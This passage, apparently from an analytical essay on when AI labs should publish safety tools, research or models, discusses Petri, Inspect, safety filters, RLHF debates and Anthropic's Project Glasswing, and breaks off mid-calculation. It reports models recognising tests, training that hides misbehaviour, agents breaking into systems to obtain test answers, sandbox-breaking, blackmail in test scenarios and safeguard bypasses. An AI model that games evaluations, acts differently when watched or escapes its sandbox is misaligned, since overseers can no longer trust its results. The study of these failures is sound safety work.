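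No builder can recall copies that people have already downloaded. OpenAI can't switch its filter off, because the models run on users' own infrastructure. But a builder can release a repaired version, and users of a testing tool have good reason to adopt it. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and rewrote many of the old ones to make them more realistic.

### Passing the test without improving

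A developer can train a model to pass a safety test without making it any safer. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained Claude Sonnet 4 to pass one of Anthropic's own tests, which puts a model in fictional dilemmas where it might blackmail someone or sabotage research. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI resisted similar temptations reduced the model's rate of misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. When the transcripts also explained the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this data it reached about 1%.

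Separate automated audits showed no matching improvement. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer overall. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised people on their own ethical dilemmas, improved the test score just as much and also improved the results of a broader audit. Whether a better score means a safer model therefore depends on the training method.

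Anthropic could train against its own test without a public release. Releasing a test gives other developers the same opportunity, but later models may then read about the test in their training data, a problem that a private test mostly avoids. Kutasov and colleagues chose models that had finished their initial training before Anthropic published the scenario, so the models couldn't already know it.

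Developers can reduce this problem by sharing the software and keeping some of the scenarios private. Petri makes this easy because it needs only a new instruction to create a new scenario. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) ran Petri on Inspect and told the auditor to invent a new scenario each time, so a model that had memorised Petri's public scenarios would have gained much less from having done so.

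Models can also recognise a test they have never read about. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the second *International AI Safety Report* that this has become more common and could allow dangerous capabilities to go unnoticed. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured how easily four models could recognise a test. They showed each model a Petri transcript next to a real conversation and asked which was more realistic. A model that couldn't tell them apart would choose the Petri transcript about half the time.

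| Model | Standard Petri chosen as more realistic | After improvements |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

For the improved version, the auditor wrote several drafts of each step, a copy of the tested model criticised them, and the most convincing draft went into the conversation. Even then, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 almost always spotted the test. The models were asked to look for a test, so these figures probably overstate how often models notice one unprompted.

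Most of the clues that an audit is a test seem to come from artificial details. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor real instructions, tool descriptions and code, and the share of audits that passed as real rose from 4.6% to 32.8% in their coding scenarios. Tests from a private tool with the same made-up details would have been just as easy to recognise, so the problem depends mainly on how people build the test.

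It is less clear how much recognising a test distorts a model's results. Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated when the test became more realistic. In Ahlqvist and colleagues' experiments, three models showed more worrying behaviour in the more realistic audits, while GPT-5.5 showed less. The standard version of Petri may therefore make some models look safer than they are.

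Releasing Petri helped people find and repair this weakness. Eight of the nine researchers on the Ahlqvist paper worked outside Anthropic, although the company supplied most of the computing power. The researchers have published their improvements for others to use. If Anthropic had kept Petri to itself, models could still have recognised its audits, but fewer people would have been able to measure the problem.

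### Public filters and false assurance

Releasing a filter carries a more direct risk, because attackers can practise on their own copy without anyone noticing. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 filters and found that disguised requests could sharply reduce the accuracy of even leading ones. This doesn't show that publication caused the weakness, since a private filter with the same flaw would fail on the same requests. Keeping a filter private doesn't guarantee safety either. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated attack that works against the best-defended AI systems.

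An attacker can download gpt-oss-safeguard but not the policy a particular website has given it or the other checks around it. A website can also change its policy without retraining the model. The danger is greater if many websites use the same published policy with no second check, because one successful attack would work on all of them.

False assurance may be the more common failure. One filter in *GuardNet* (2026) had a perfect score on a test that overlapped with public data but scored zero on a set of unfamiliar prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that Qwen3Guard-8B judged 91.0% of public test prompts correctly but only 33.8% of new ones. A company that chose either filter for its public score would have greatly overestimated how well it handled new prompts.

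Testing tools can mislead people in the same way. *ANCHOR* (2026) compares Petri with an auditor that its researchers trained for the job and connected to working coding agents that take real actions. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 13.0 for harm and risk under Petri and 82.1 under ANCHOR. The researchers then gave Petri their own tasks and a stronger auditor model, but Haiku's score barely changed, at 12.9. ANCHOR pushes models much harder, so its score doesn't estimate how they behave in ordinary use. But a low Petri score doesn't show that a model will resist a determined user.

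A weak safety tool gives false assurance to the company that owns it and, if released, can mislead everyone who adopts it. If ten laboratories all get good results on the same Petri scenarios, they have much less evidence than ten independent tests would provide. Apollo hoped that other evaluators would converge on Inspect so that tests would be easier to share, but an error in Inspect would then affect all of them. However, ANCHOR could expose Petri's limits only because its researchers had access to the tool. Users of a public tool benefit most if they also run at least one test that doesn't depend on it.

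Some of the worst incidents in AI testing had little to do with releasing tools. On 28 July 2026, AISI found that agents in one of its cyber evaluations, which had open internet access and some safety filters switched off, had acted against real people and organisations. The same month, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to a public test. Stricter isolation of the agents might have prevented these incidents, but keeping Inspect or Petri private would not have prevented either one.

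### The tool and the model inside it

Inspect and Petri contain no language model. They send instructions to models the user already has, so releasing them gives nobody access to a more capable system. Gemma Scope 2 includes trained networks, but these only help people study Gemma 3, which Google had already released. Someone might use them to find and weaken the features that make Gemma refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) can also retrain it to comply.

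The OpenAI filter is different because it is itself a language model, with about 120 billion parameters in its larger version, and someone could use it as a chatbot. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) acknowledges this and describes tests of how safely the models behave in conversation. The report also notes that the models are versions of OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, with no extra training data on biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI concluded that its earlier study of the worst harm gpt-oss could do also applied to the filter.

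That argument works because gpt-oss was already public. Releasing the filter added little risk, since anyone who wanted to misuse it could have used the original model instead. If OpenAI had released a filter built from its strongest unreleased model, calling it a safety tool would not have made it less useful to attackers, and the company would first have had to justify releasing the model itself.

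A developer also cannot rely on safeguards built into open weights, since others can retrain them. In October 2026, AISI reported that leaving dangerous material out of the training data was an effective safeguard for open protein models, but that later training might undo it. A capable model could also do far more harm than a flawed test. In the earlier example of five assessors, letting any one of them act was worthwhile when harm was modest but not when it was rare and large. Test software probably fits the first case, and the weights of a highly capable model probably fit the second.

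The effect of releasing a model's weights depends on what else is available. AISI found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro have cyber abilities similar to those of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Releasing a model no stronger than these changes little, but publishing the weights of a leading closed model gives attackers its abilities months sooner, and the developer cannot take the weights back.

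### What strict deference would have withheld

If silence counted as refusal, strict deference would have blocked all four releases, because no builder got the consent of everyone who could have released a similar tool. Some releases might have gone ahead if the builders had asked. If each of these tools had V = +1 in the original model, five actors who had to agree unanimously would have withheld an average of 2.3 of the four.

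If OpenAI had not released gpt-oss-safeguard, the filter itself would have been the smallest loss. Other open filters already existed, and users can now get similar results from general models. On a combined set of tests in *AdaGuard* (2026), the smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard scored 90.5, while Gemma 4, an open model with no special training as a filter, scored 90.3. OpenAI says that a filter trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform its models. These alternatives also limit the harm from the release, because attackers already had other filters to practise on.

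Without Inspect, organisations would still have tested models, but they would have duplicated one another's work. Apollo had run tens of thousands of tests on its own framework before it switched. It accepted less control and a move that might take weeks, partly because Inspect would provide features that Apollo would need months to build. Converting tests for partners who used other software had also been painful. If strict deference had prevented Inspect's release, the main loss would have been a common standard, which a set of private frameworks can't replace.

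If Anthropic had kept Petri private, it would still have audited its own models, and AISI might still have had access, since it used an early version before the public release. Google DeepMind has since built a similar system, Gram, for its Gemini models. That suggests other large developers could have managed without Petri, although Gram follows Petri's design and might have appeared later without it. University researchers and small organisations would have lost more, because they would have had to build an auditor themselves before they could study one.

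Of these tools, Gemma Scope 2 was the least likely to have been built by anyone else. Few organisations outside the large laboratories could have paid for tools covering every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model, and a rival laboratory would have had little reason to build them for Google's models. Researchers would still have had the first Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind (2024) released for two models of the previous generation, the larger with 9 billion parameters. Even Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says that the team has made basic research on such tools a lower priority. If the team had waited for every other capable laboratory to agree, it might have turned to other work before they had all answered.

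## Publishing alignment research

Most of these tools can test a model without making it better at anything. Alignment research, which looks for ways to make AI systems do what people intend, is harder to separate from capabilities work because every developer wants a model that follows instructions and notices its own errors. The laboratory's error-reporting method is an example. Alignment researchers have argued for years about when to publish such results, and much of the argument has been about interpretability.

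### The case for withholding

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, supports interpretability research. But in 2023 he encouraged researchers to keep private any findings that could significantly advance capabilities. *I Would Have Solved Alignment*, an essay from the same year, quotes his advice as an example of excessive caution.

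The case for withholding alignment research starts from the claim that people who understand how a model works can improve it more easily. For example, designers of new kinds of model took ideas from Anthropic's work on "induction heads", parts of a language model that detect a repeated pattern in a text and continue it. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* reports that one such design, H3, alarmed safety researchers enough to start a debate about publication. The post concludes that H3 shouldn't change anyone's mind much, because few proposed improvements to neural networks last, though one that did could have a very large effect.

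*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* offers better evidence. It credits many fundamental improvements to long study of attention, the mechanism that lets a model relate each word to the others. But much of that study was informal and looked little like the structured analysis that most interpretability researchers do.

Interpretability may help capabilities more as it becomes more useful for safety. Some researchers think that reliably detecting deception requires understanding a language model well enough to write a comparable one by hand, and that anyone with that understanding could also build far stronger models. If they are right, interpretability research has been harmless so far only because its tools are still weak. But its usefulness for safety could grow faster than its usefulness for capabilities. A tool can detect lies in an existing model without revealing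 how to design a better model, and many changes that make networks easier to interpret also make them perform worse.

Most people who read a machine-learning paper care more about performance than alignment, and nobody can withdraw an idea once others have read it. Soares accepted that secrecy also slows safety research. He guessed that the field was not yet close to dangerous insights and said it needed to grow. He preferred a network of researchers from different organisations who would share results freely with one another and promise not to use them to advance capabilities.

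### The case for publishing

*I Would Have Solved Alignment* accepts that good alignment work will have implications for capabilities, but argues against restraint. Researchers who avoid every topic with such implications will avoid the most promising ones. If they also stop talking freely to one another, their work will get worse, and the people building the most powerful systems will never see it. This restraint will slow AI progress only slightly, because developers who don't share the researchers' worries will carry on as before.

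In 2018, MIRI decided to keep most results internal unless someone explicitly chose to release them. Some of its researchers were guarded even with other alignment researchers because they feared their way of thinking would eventually reach OpenAI. According to a later account quoted in the essay, they had too little evidence for this fear and "should have shared more". Outsiders can't easily judge whether that is right, because they don't know what MIRI withheld.

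A simpler argument for publishing is that the safety field is much smaller than the capabilities field, so the same amount of help speeds it up more. Suppose that 1,000 people work on safety and 50,000 on capabilities, and that a published result saves each field 20 person-years of work. The safety field gains about a week and the capabilities field about three and a half hours. With these invented figures, publishing would lose more time than it gained only if the result saved capabilities researchers more than fifty times as much work as it saved safety researchers.

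That reasoning fails for a result that makes every training run more efficient. A method that cut the computing power needed to train a model by 5% would save more for people who do more training, so the larger field would get most of the saving.

The harm from secrecy also depends on how a field advances. If interpretability needs one great insight, a small group might find it in private. But if it advances as most software does, through thousands of small fixes by people who use the tools every day, a closed group will produce much worse tools.

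In the discussion below the essay, its author attributes excessive caution partly to psychology. People fear making things worse more than they value making them better, and they feel more responsible for what they do than for what they fail to do. They also take vague harms more seriously than equally vague benefits, which they dismiss. These tendencies would cause errors of omission even among people who didn't know about the unilateralist's curse.

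But the essay does not estimate how much time withholding research would gain. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, objected that some publications might speed up AI a great deal for very little benefit, and that nobody can recognise these without weighing the speedup against the benefit. He withholds ideas that would be important if true and that people would have to discover anyway to build very powerful AI. Once someone else publishes such an idea, he can discuss the safety work that depends on it.

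Byrnes's rule suits ideas that lose little safety value when delayed. It is a poor fit for the error-reporting method, because developers could use that method on models they are deploying today.

### Judging each result separately

One proposal from the 2023 debate treats publication as a matter of degree. A researcher can send a draft to a few trusted people, post it on a forum where many readers care about alignment, put a paper online, or submit it to a large conference. Most of the direct benefit to alignment comes from a fairly small community, so sharing work with a narrow audience can achieve much of it. Wider publication brings new recruits, outside criticism and academic credit, but it also reaches more people who will use the result only to improve AI performance.

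Under this proposal, a basic insight into how networks learn should first be shared with the smallest audience, because it could change how everyone builds them. Techniques for detecting something inside an existing model carry less risk, and another example of a known phenomenon carries almost none. A researcher who is unsure should ask someone more senior.

Some researchers doubt that anyone can sort results this way. They think understanding a network and improving it are so closely connected that people may not learn which use a result favours until years after publication. Asking a senior colleague is also of limited help, since the experienced researchers in the TASTE study often disagreed about which safety proposals were better.

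Others object that the proposal is too cautious. They think safety researchers win approval for worrying about capabilities, even though their field is so small that they should publish nearly everything. Another objection is that deciding at publication is too late, because researchers who expect a result to be too dangerous to publish should usually work on something else. That is good advice for planning research, but the laboratory in our example has already developed its method.

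### Training from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the safety technique that helped make chatbots profitable, is the hardest case for these rules. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model then learns to give answers that the second scores highly.

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Paul Christiano defended the work he did on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He argued that researchers had to solve basic problems before they could study harder ones, and that more ambitious proposals use the same techniques. He made what he called a wild guess that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

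Christiano was writing shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT, which by one estimate had 100 million monthly users within two months. A critic replied that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI, and that RLHF deserved most of the credit because little else separated ChatGPT from earlier models. Christiano answered that the underlying model had improved, that the chat interface made it easy to use, and that training on examples of good conversations would have worked about as well as RLHF.

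The two came closer when they compared figures. The critic put total investment in AI for 2023 at $200–500 billion, which made $10 billion an increase of 2–5%. Christiano guessed that an increase of that size would bring very powerful AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. Allowing for other effects, he thought not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed such AI by one to four weeks. The critic estimated 8–16 weeks, partly because the new money would go more directly towards very powerful AI and ChatGPT might have intensified a race between Google and Microsoft.

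These estimates are for the release of ChatGPT, and RLHF caused only part of its effect. The critic attributed at least half of the effect to RLHF, which implies at least four to eight weeks. Compared with that, saving the whole safety field one week of work, as in the earlier example, looks like a poor trade. Christiano thought RLHF accounted for a much smaller share of one to four weeks, in which case the trade could easily have been worthwhile.

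They also disagreed about whether others would have developed RLHF anyway. Christiano thought so, but the critic complained that defenders of the work had argued both that RLHF was inevitable and that their own contribution mattered. If somebody else would have produced the method a year later, Christiano's work did less harm and less good.

Christiano himself gave a strong argument against the work's value. The safety methods he had hoped to build on RLHF mostly didn't work well on models as capable as GPT-3, and they needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for others to develop RLHF, losing little of the benefit, and spent those years on approaches that worked with smaller models.

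In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved erratically, and the critic took this as evidence of what happens without RLHF. But the claim that Microsoft hadn't used RLHF was a guess, and another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained the model poorly.

The case-by-case proposal would probably have allowed the publication of RLHF, because the method wasn't a basic insight into how networks learn and its early versions gave little sign of a mass-market product. If the critic is right, most of the harm came from making models easier to sell. A laboratory should therefore ask whether a result would help developers attract customers as well as build a stronger model. The error-reporting method would almost certainly attract customers.

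Commercial value also has an advantage, because it gives careless developers a reason to adopt the result. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* warns that money may lead reckless laboratories to reject even convincing safety research, while cautious ones accept it and may turn down profitable contracts on safety grounds. A safety method that costs money may therefore spread mainly among the developers who need it least, but nearly all developers will adopt one that also improves the product.

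### What laboratories leave unpublished

Fear of advancing capabilities explains only some of the research that labs withhold. *On Closed-Door AI Safety Research* quotes Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, who wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work was unpublished and that it should release more. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, said the company publishes most of its research relevant to existential risk. Steven Adler, a former employee, said he had met resistance when trying to publish such research. The safety work French-Owen described dealt mostly with practical risks, such as abuse and political bias, so he and Gao may both be right.

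Google DeepMind tightened its publication rules in the same period. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) cites a Financial Times report, based on accounts from seven current and former DeepMind scientists, that stricter vetting was meant to protect the company's competitive position. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that the new rules placed a six-month embargo on some papers and required several approvals. Each additional approver can veto a paper, with the effects described earlier.

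Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that researchers also told the Financial Times the company had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's models and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's. These accounts concern AI research in general, so they don't show how much safety work was affected. But if companies apply the same filter to safety results, the published record will be too reassuring. Suppose half of all safety tests find a serious problem, and companies publish 90% of the reassuring results but only 30% of the worrying ones. Only a quarter of published tests would then show a serious problem.

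Bad publicity gives companies a reason to filter what they publish. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional test scenarios, and that it might contact the authorities if it believed a user was doing something seriously wrong. News articles vilified Claude, and some readers thought contacting the authorities was an advertised feature, although Anthropic had described such behaviour as a concerning extreme. A company that kept similar findings private would have avoided those headlines.

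Self-driving cars offer a cleaner example, because crash data can save lives and is little use to anyone who wants to do harm. Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) interviewed twelve employees at companies that develop these cars for *My Precious Crash Data*. The interviewees regarded safety knowledge as a private competitive advantage. The data was also expensive to prepare, could reveal how a company's models worked, and was politically difficult to share even within the company. Twelve interviews can't show how common these attitudes are, but the companies rarely share more than the law requires, which is consistent with what the interviewees described.

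AI safety work can also go unpublished for more innocent reasons. Writing a paper takes weeks, many results are small improvements on known methods, and laboratories under pressure to release products reward people for improving those products. Some findings should stay private, such as instructions for bypassing a deployed model's safeguards. *On Closed-Door AI Safety Research* itself concludes that ordinary reasons like these probably explain most unpublished work. An Anthropic researcher told its author that staff were "generally very free to publish things" but weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it.

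If a rival didn't publish the error-reporting method because it was too busy to write a paper or wanted to protect its lead, its silence is weak evidence against publishing, since the decision wasn't based on the risks. It might have had a better reason if it feared that publishing would improve others' capabilities.

### Flaws in software and flaws in models

People who favour openness often compare AI research with computer security, where publishing a flaw usually helps defenders once the vendor has had time to repair it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warn against relying on this comparison. With software, a patch is often quick to write, removes the flaw completely and reaches users automatically, and attackers are fairly likely to find the flaw without help.

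AI misuse often exploits social habits. Criminals have imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone, for example, and people can't easily stop treating a familiar voice as proof of identity. Software might detect such fakes, but attackers can train their systems to evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research does more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and that this happens more often than in computer security. They leave out wider benefits such as scientific progress, so their conclusion doesn't settle whether publishing is harmful overall.

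Alignment findings fit the software comparison better than voice imitation does. If a laboratory discovers that a common training method makes models deceptive, a small number of developers can fix the problem by changing their training, and the public doesn't need to change its habits. The fix may be expensive, and it won't reach copies of open models that people have already downloaded.

With the error-reporting method, the concern is instead that careless developers will use it to build more powerful systems. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that their framework can cover unintended harm as well as deliberate attacks. Publication makes the most difference to people who have the skill to use a result but not to discover it. Here those people probably work at developers somewhat behind the leaders. Withholding the code while publishing the idea would hardly slow them, because a capable team can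 write its own code.

Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the common excuse that publishing does little harm because another group will soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Suppose each of five laboratories thinks a result is harmful but believes each of the others has a 50% chance of publishing it. Each calculates a 94% chance that the result will come out anyway and concludes that its own publication would add only 6% of the harm. If all five act on that reasoning, the result will certainly come out, even though all five would have preferred that nobody publish it.

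This limits the earlier argument that acting alone is safer when the harm would happen anyway. Zhang could rely on that argument because the virus was already spreading, and a security researcher can rely on it when attackers are likely to find the flaw. A laboratory shouldn't rely on it when the harm would come from other well-meaning laboratories making the same excuse. But the question also counts against secrecy, since few people would want every laboratory to withhold a useful safety result to stay ahead.

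### Sharing among laboratories

Laboratories can also share results with one another without publishing them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023, exists partly for this purpose. *On Closed-Door AI Safety Research* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed an agreement through the Forum in March 2025 to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and capability advances specific to the most powerful models.

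The public description doesn't appear to include methods for preventing the problems, such as alignment techniques, and doesn't make clear how binding the agreement is. Voluntary promises in this field have a mixed record. Google and other companies promised at a 2024 summit to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks. According to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025), Google then published a six-page safety document for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after making the model available.

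The Forum seems best suited to findings that companies keep private out of embarrassment, since their lawyers and press officers may let rivals see evidence of dangerous behaviour that they wouldn't want in a newspaper. Sandhaus and colleagues suggest that car companies share a virtual platform that would reproduce dangerous road situations without revealing how any company's models handle them. AI laboratories could likewise exchange the scenarios in which their models misbehave while keeping their training methods private.

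Sharing works less well for dual-use methods, because the Forum's members are the companies most able to turn them into stronger models. AI companies have many uses for a better training method, whereas the DNA companies had little use for the screening research beyond repairing their software. In the earlier example, managed access was worth 0.44 because vetted users accounted for only 10% of the possible harm. If the Forum's members accounted for 80% of it, sharing would be worth only 0.16, less than the 0.20 for full publication. Sharing only with members would also exclude university researchers, who might find mistakes that the companies had missed.

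A promise not to use shared results for capabilities, as in Soares's network, would reduce this problem if outsiders could check that members kept it. Checking would be almost impossible with the error-reporting method, because any company that used it for safety would also get a more useful product.

### Results that one laboratory can publish

The table applies these arguments to a laboratory that has checked its results and can't easily get a vote from its rivals.

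| Kind of result | Main danger of publishing | Publish without others' consent? |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that a model or training method is unsafe | Bad publicity, mostly for the laboratory itself | Yes |
| A way to detect problems in existing models, or a further example of a known finding | Developers may train models to pass the test | Yes |
| A working attack on a deployed model | Immediate misuse | No; tell the developer first and set a deadline |
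| A training method that improves safety and usefulness together | Faster commercial competition | Only if the gain in capability is small |
| A basic insight that would make all training cheaper | A large and permanent gain in capability | No |

The first two kinds meet the conditions for acting alone most clearly. Much of the burden falls on the laboratory that publishes, others can check the result, and delay lets developers deploy models with problems they could have known about. A demonstration that contains dangerous details is the exception, but the laboratory can leave those details out and still report the problem.

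A laboratory shouldn't publish a basic insight on its own judgment, because the effects could be very large and nobody can reverse them. If the insight is also important for safety, the laboratory should show it to a few competent outsiders, including some with no stake in the company's success, and follow their majority judgment about who else should see it, so that a single objection isn't enough to suppress the work.

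The error-reporting method belongs in the fourth row. Before deciding, the laboratory can train two copies of a model, one with the method and one without, and compare them on tasks unrelated to safety. It should also estimate how many customers the improvement would attract, since the main dispute over RLHF was about commercial success. If both effects are small, the laboratory can publish the method despite its rivals' silence. If either is large, it should first ask outsiders for their judgment. While it waits, it can publish its evidence that current models conceal or overlook their own mistakes, which would warn other developers without giving them the method.

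## Giving defenders powerful AI first

An AI company can face the same choice over a whole model. In April 2026, Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. The company did not release it to the public, but gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar.

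### Holding back and acting at once

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and adds more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It expected similar models to spread soon, perhaps to people less committed to safety, so it wanted defenders to start at once. But it did not yet have safeguards that could stop the public from misusing the model.

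People who worry about the unilateralist's curse could call this decision either restraint or action. Anthropic held the model back from general release, but it also took a risk by sharing it with some fifty organisations instead of keeping it private, because any of them might misuse the model or let somebody else in. Anthropic made both choices itself, and its announcement mentions discussions with US officials about the model's abilities but no outside approval.

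The unilateralist's curse was weak at that point, since nobody else could release this model. It grows stronger as other developers build comparable models, because the first to release one without safeguards would undo everyone else's restraint.

After that, Anthropic made some decisions with others. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company added about 150 organisations in June after several weeks of work with partners, maintainers and the US government. A week later, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for everybody and passed requests on some risky topics to a weaker model. Anthropic lifted some of those safeguards in Mythos 5, which it gave to a small group of defenders.

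A US directive then forced Anthropic to disable Fable 5 worldwide, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that the government imposed export controls because someone had found a way round the safeguards. The model was back by 1 July with a filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Later checks like this make acting alone less dangerous. This one worked because users had no copy of the model's weights, so Anthropic could switch it off.

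### From chosen partners to tiers

In August, Anthropic began putting Mythos 5 inside security products. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that users of these products receive a suggested patch or an alert but cannot give the model instructions. The company therefore does not need to trust these users as much as it trusts people with direct access.

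In October, Anthropic opened three tiers of direct access to applicants. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) and The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) describe them. Defense Access covers work such as responding to incidents and confirming suspected flaws. Red Team Access adds authorised attempts to break into an organisation's systems to test them. Specialized Access has the fewest safeguards and is reserved for a few verified organisations, including the existing Glasswing partners.

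The Hacker News also reports a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 attempted 50 cybersecurity tasks. The safeguards blocked all 50 for users outside the programme and 46 for users in the Defense tier. They blocked none in the Red Team tier, where the model completed 34 tasks, the same number as with no safeguards. On tasks like these, protection in the Red Team tier has to come from vetting applicants and monitoring what they do.

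The newest versions, described in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), keep the same division. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, and organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, although Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as before. If most of the requests it now lets through are harmless, fewer defenders will need to apply for special access.

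### What the counts cover

The partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May, according to the first update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser. In October, Anthropic reported a total of at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities for April to July. That figure comes from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

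VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, looked at the public record instead. In November, its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed. It traced 442 CVE records (entries in the standard public catalogue of software flaws) to Anthropic's work, about 0.5% of the year's total. Attackers were known to have exploited only two of those flaws.

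These figures count different things, so they do not contradict one another. Most of the public ones come from Anthropic's (2026) dashboard for tracking flaws in open-source software and its ledger of individual findings.

| Count | Number | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Partners' serious flaws, by May | Over 10,000 | High or critical severity; details mostly private |
| Partners' verified flaws, April to July | At least 129,000 | All severities; a survey of some partners |
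| Candidates, by November | 37,966 | Every suspected open-source flaw, before any human check |
| Findings that outside firms checked | 6,376 | About 17% of candidates |
| Findings that the firms confirmed | 6,009 | Includes known flaws and ones maintainers won't fix |
| Findings that maintainers received | 5,087 | 3,225 of them without an outside check |
| Patched upstream | 629 | The project has released a fix; users may not have installed it |
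| Marked fixed in the ledger | 217 | A subset of the 629 |
| CVE records | 442 | VulnCheck's own count of flaws credited to Anthropic |

The last seven rows leave out the partners' private repairs. Microsoft, for example, can fix a flaw in its own product in a routine update without telling anyone which model found it. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, points out that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the project. The 217 fixes are therefore only part of the project's result. But we can't assume that all 129,000 flaws were fixed, since a partner can verify a flaw without repairing it.

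KIberblick also objects to VulnCheck's reading because the dashboard shows 629 fixes, nearly three times the ledger's 217. It adds that the share of findings that turn out to be real, 94.2%, applies only to those the outside firms have checked, not to all 37,966. The choice of denominator matters even more, because VulnCheck's figures imply that maintainers have fixed 0.6% of all findings, most of which never reached a maintainer. Maintainers have patched 12% of the 5,087 that did.

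Anthropic is partly responsible for this confusion. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, had already noticed in September that the dashboard showed 421 fixes while the ledger showed 202. The glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines "patched upstream" but not "fixed", so readers can't tell why the two counts differ.

The ledger's glossary defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. The number of duplicates rose from 2 to more than 1,600 between September and November, which shows that Anthropic had counted many flaws twice. VulnCheck took the increase as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic withheld them, but the number of duplicates doesn't measure how often outsiders find them.

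VulnCheck's criticism of the severity ratings is better supported. Among the flaws in the ledger that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. By May, Anthropic and the firms it hired had examined 1,752 flaws that the model considered serious and agreed that 62% of them were. If the partners' first 10,000 flaws were overrated to the same degree, about 6,000 were serious.

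### What rivals' models did to the cost of waiting

Anthropic's case for acting in April rested on what others were about to build. According to SecurityBrief US, Anthropic thought more developers could have models with abilities similar to Mythos Preview's within six to 12 months. OpenAI soon had one, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which it also kept from general release. If open models trailed Mythos Preview by four to seven months, the lag AISI measured for other leading models, an equivalent would have become available for anyone to download between August and November.

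A small calculation shows how much depends on such forecasts. Suppose that attackers reach half of all serious flaws first if they and the defenders get a powerful model at the same time, but only a tenth if defenders get it six months earlier. Let w be the probability that a rival releases a similar model to everyone, and L the probability that early access leaks to attackers at once, which would be as bad as a general release. If the company locks its model away, attackers can expect to reach a share 0.5w of the flaws first. If it gives defenders early access, the share is

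0.5L + 0.1w(1 − L)

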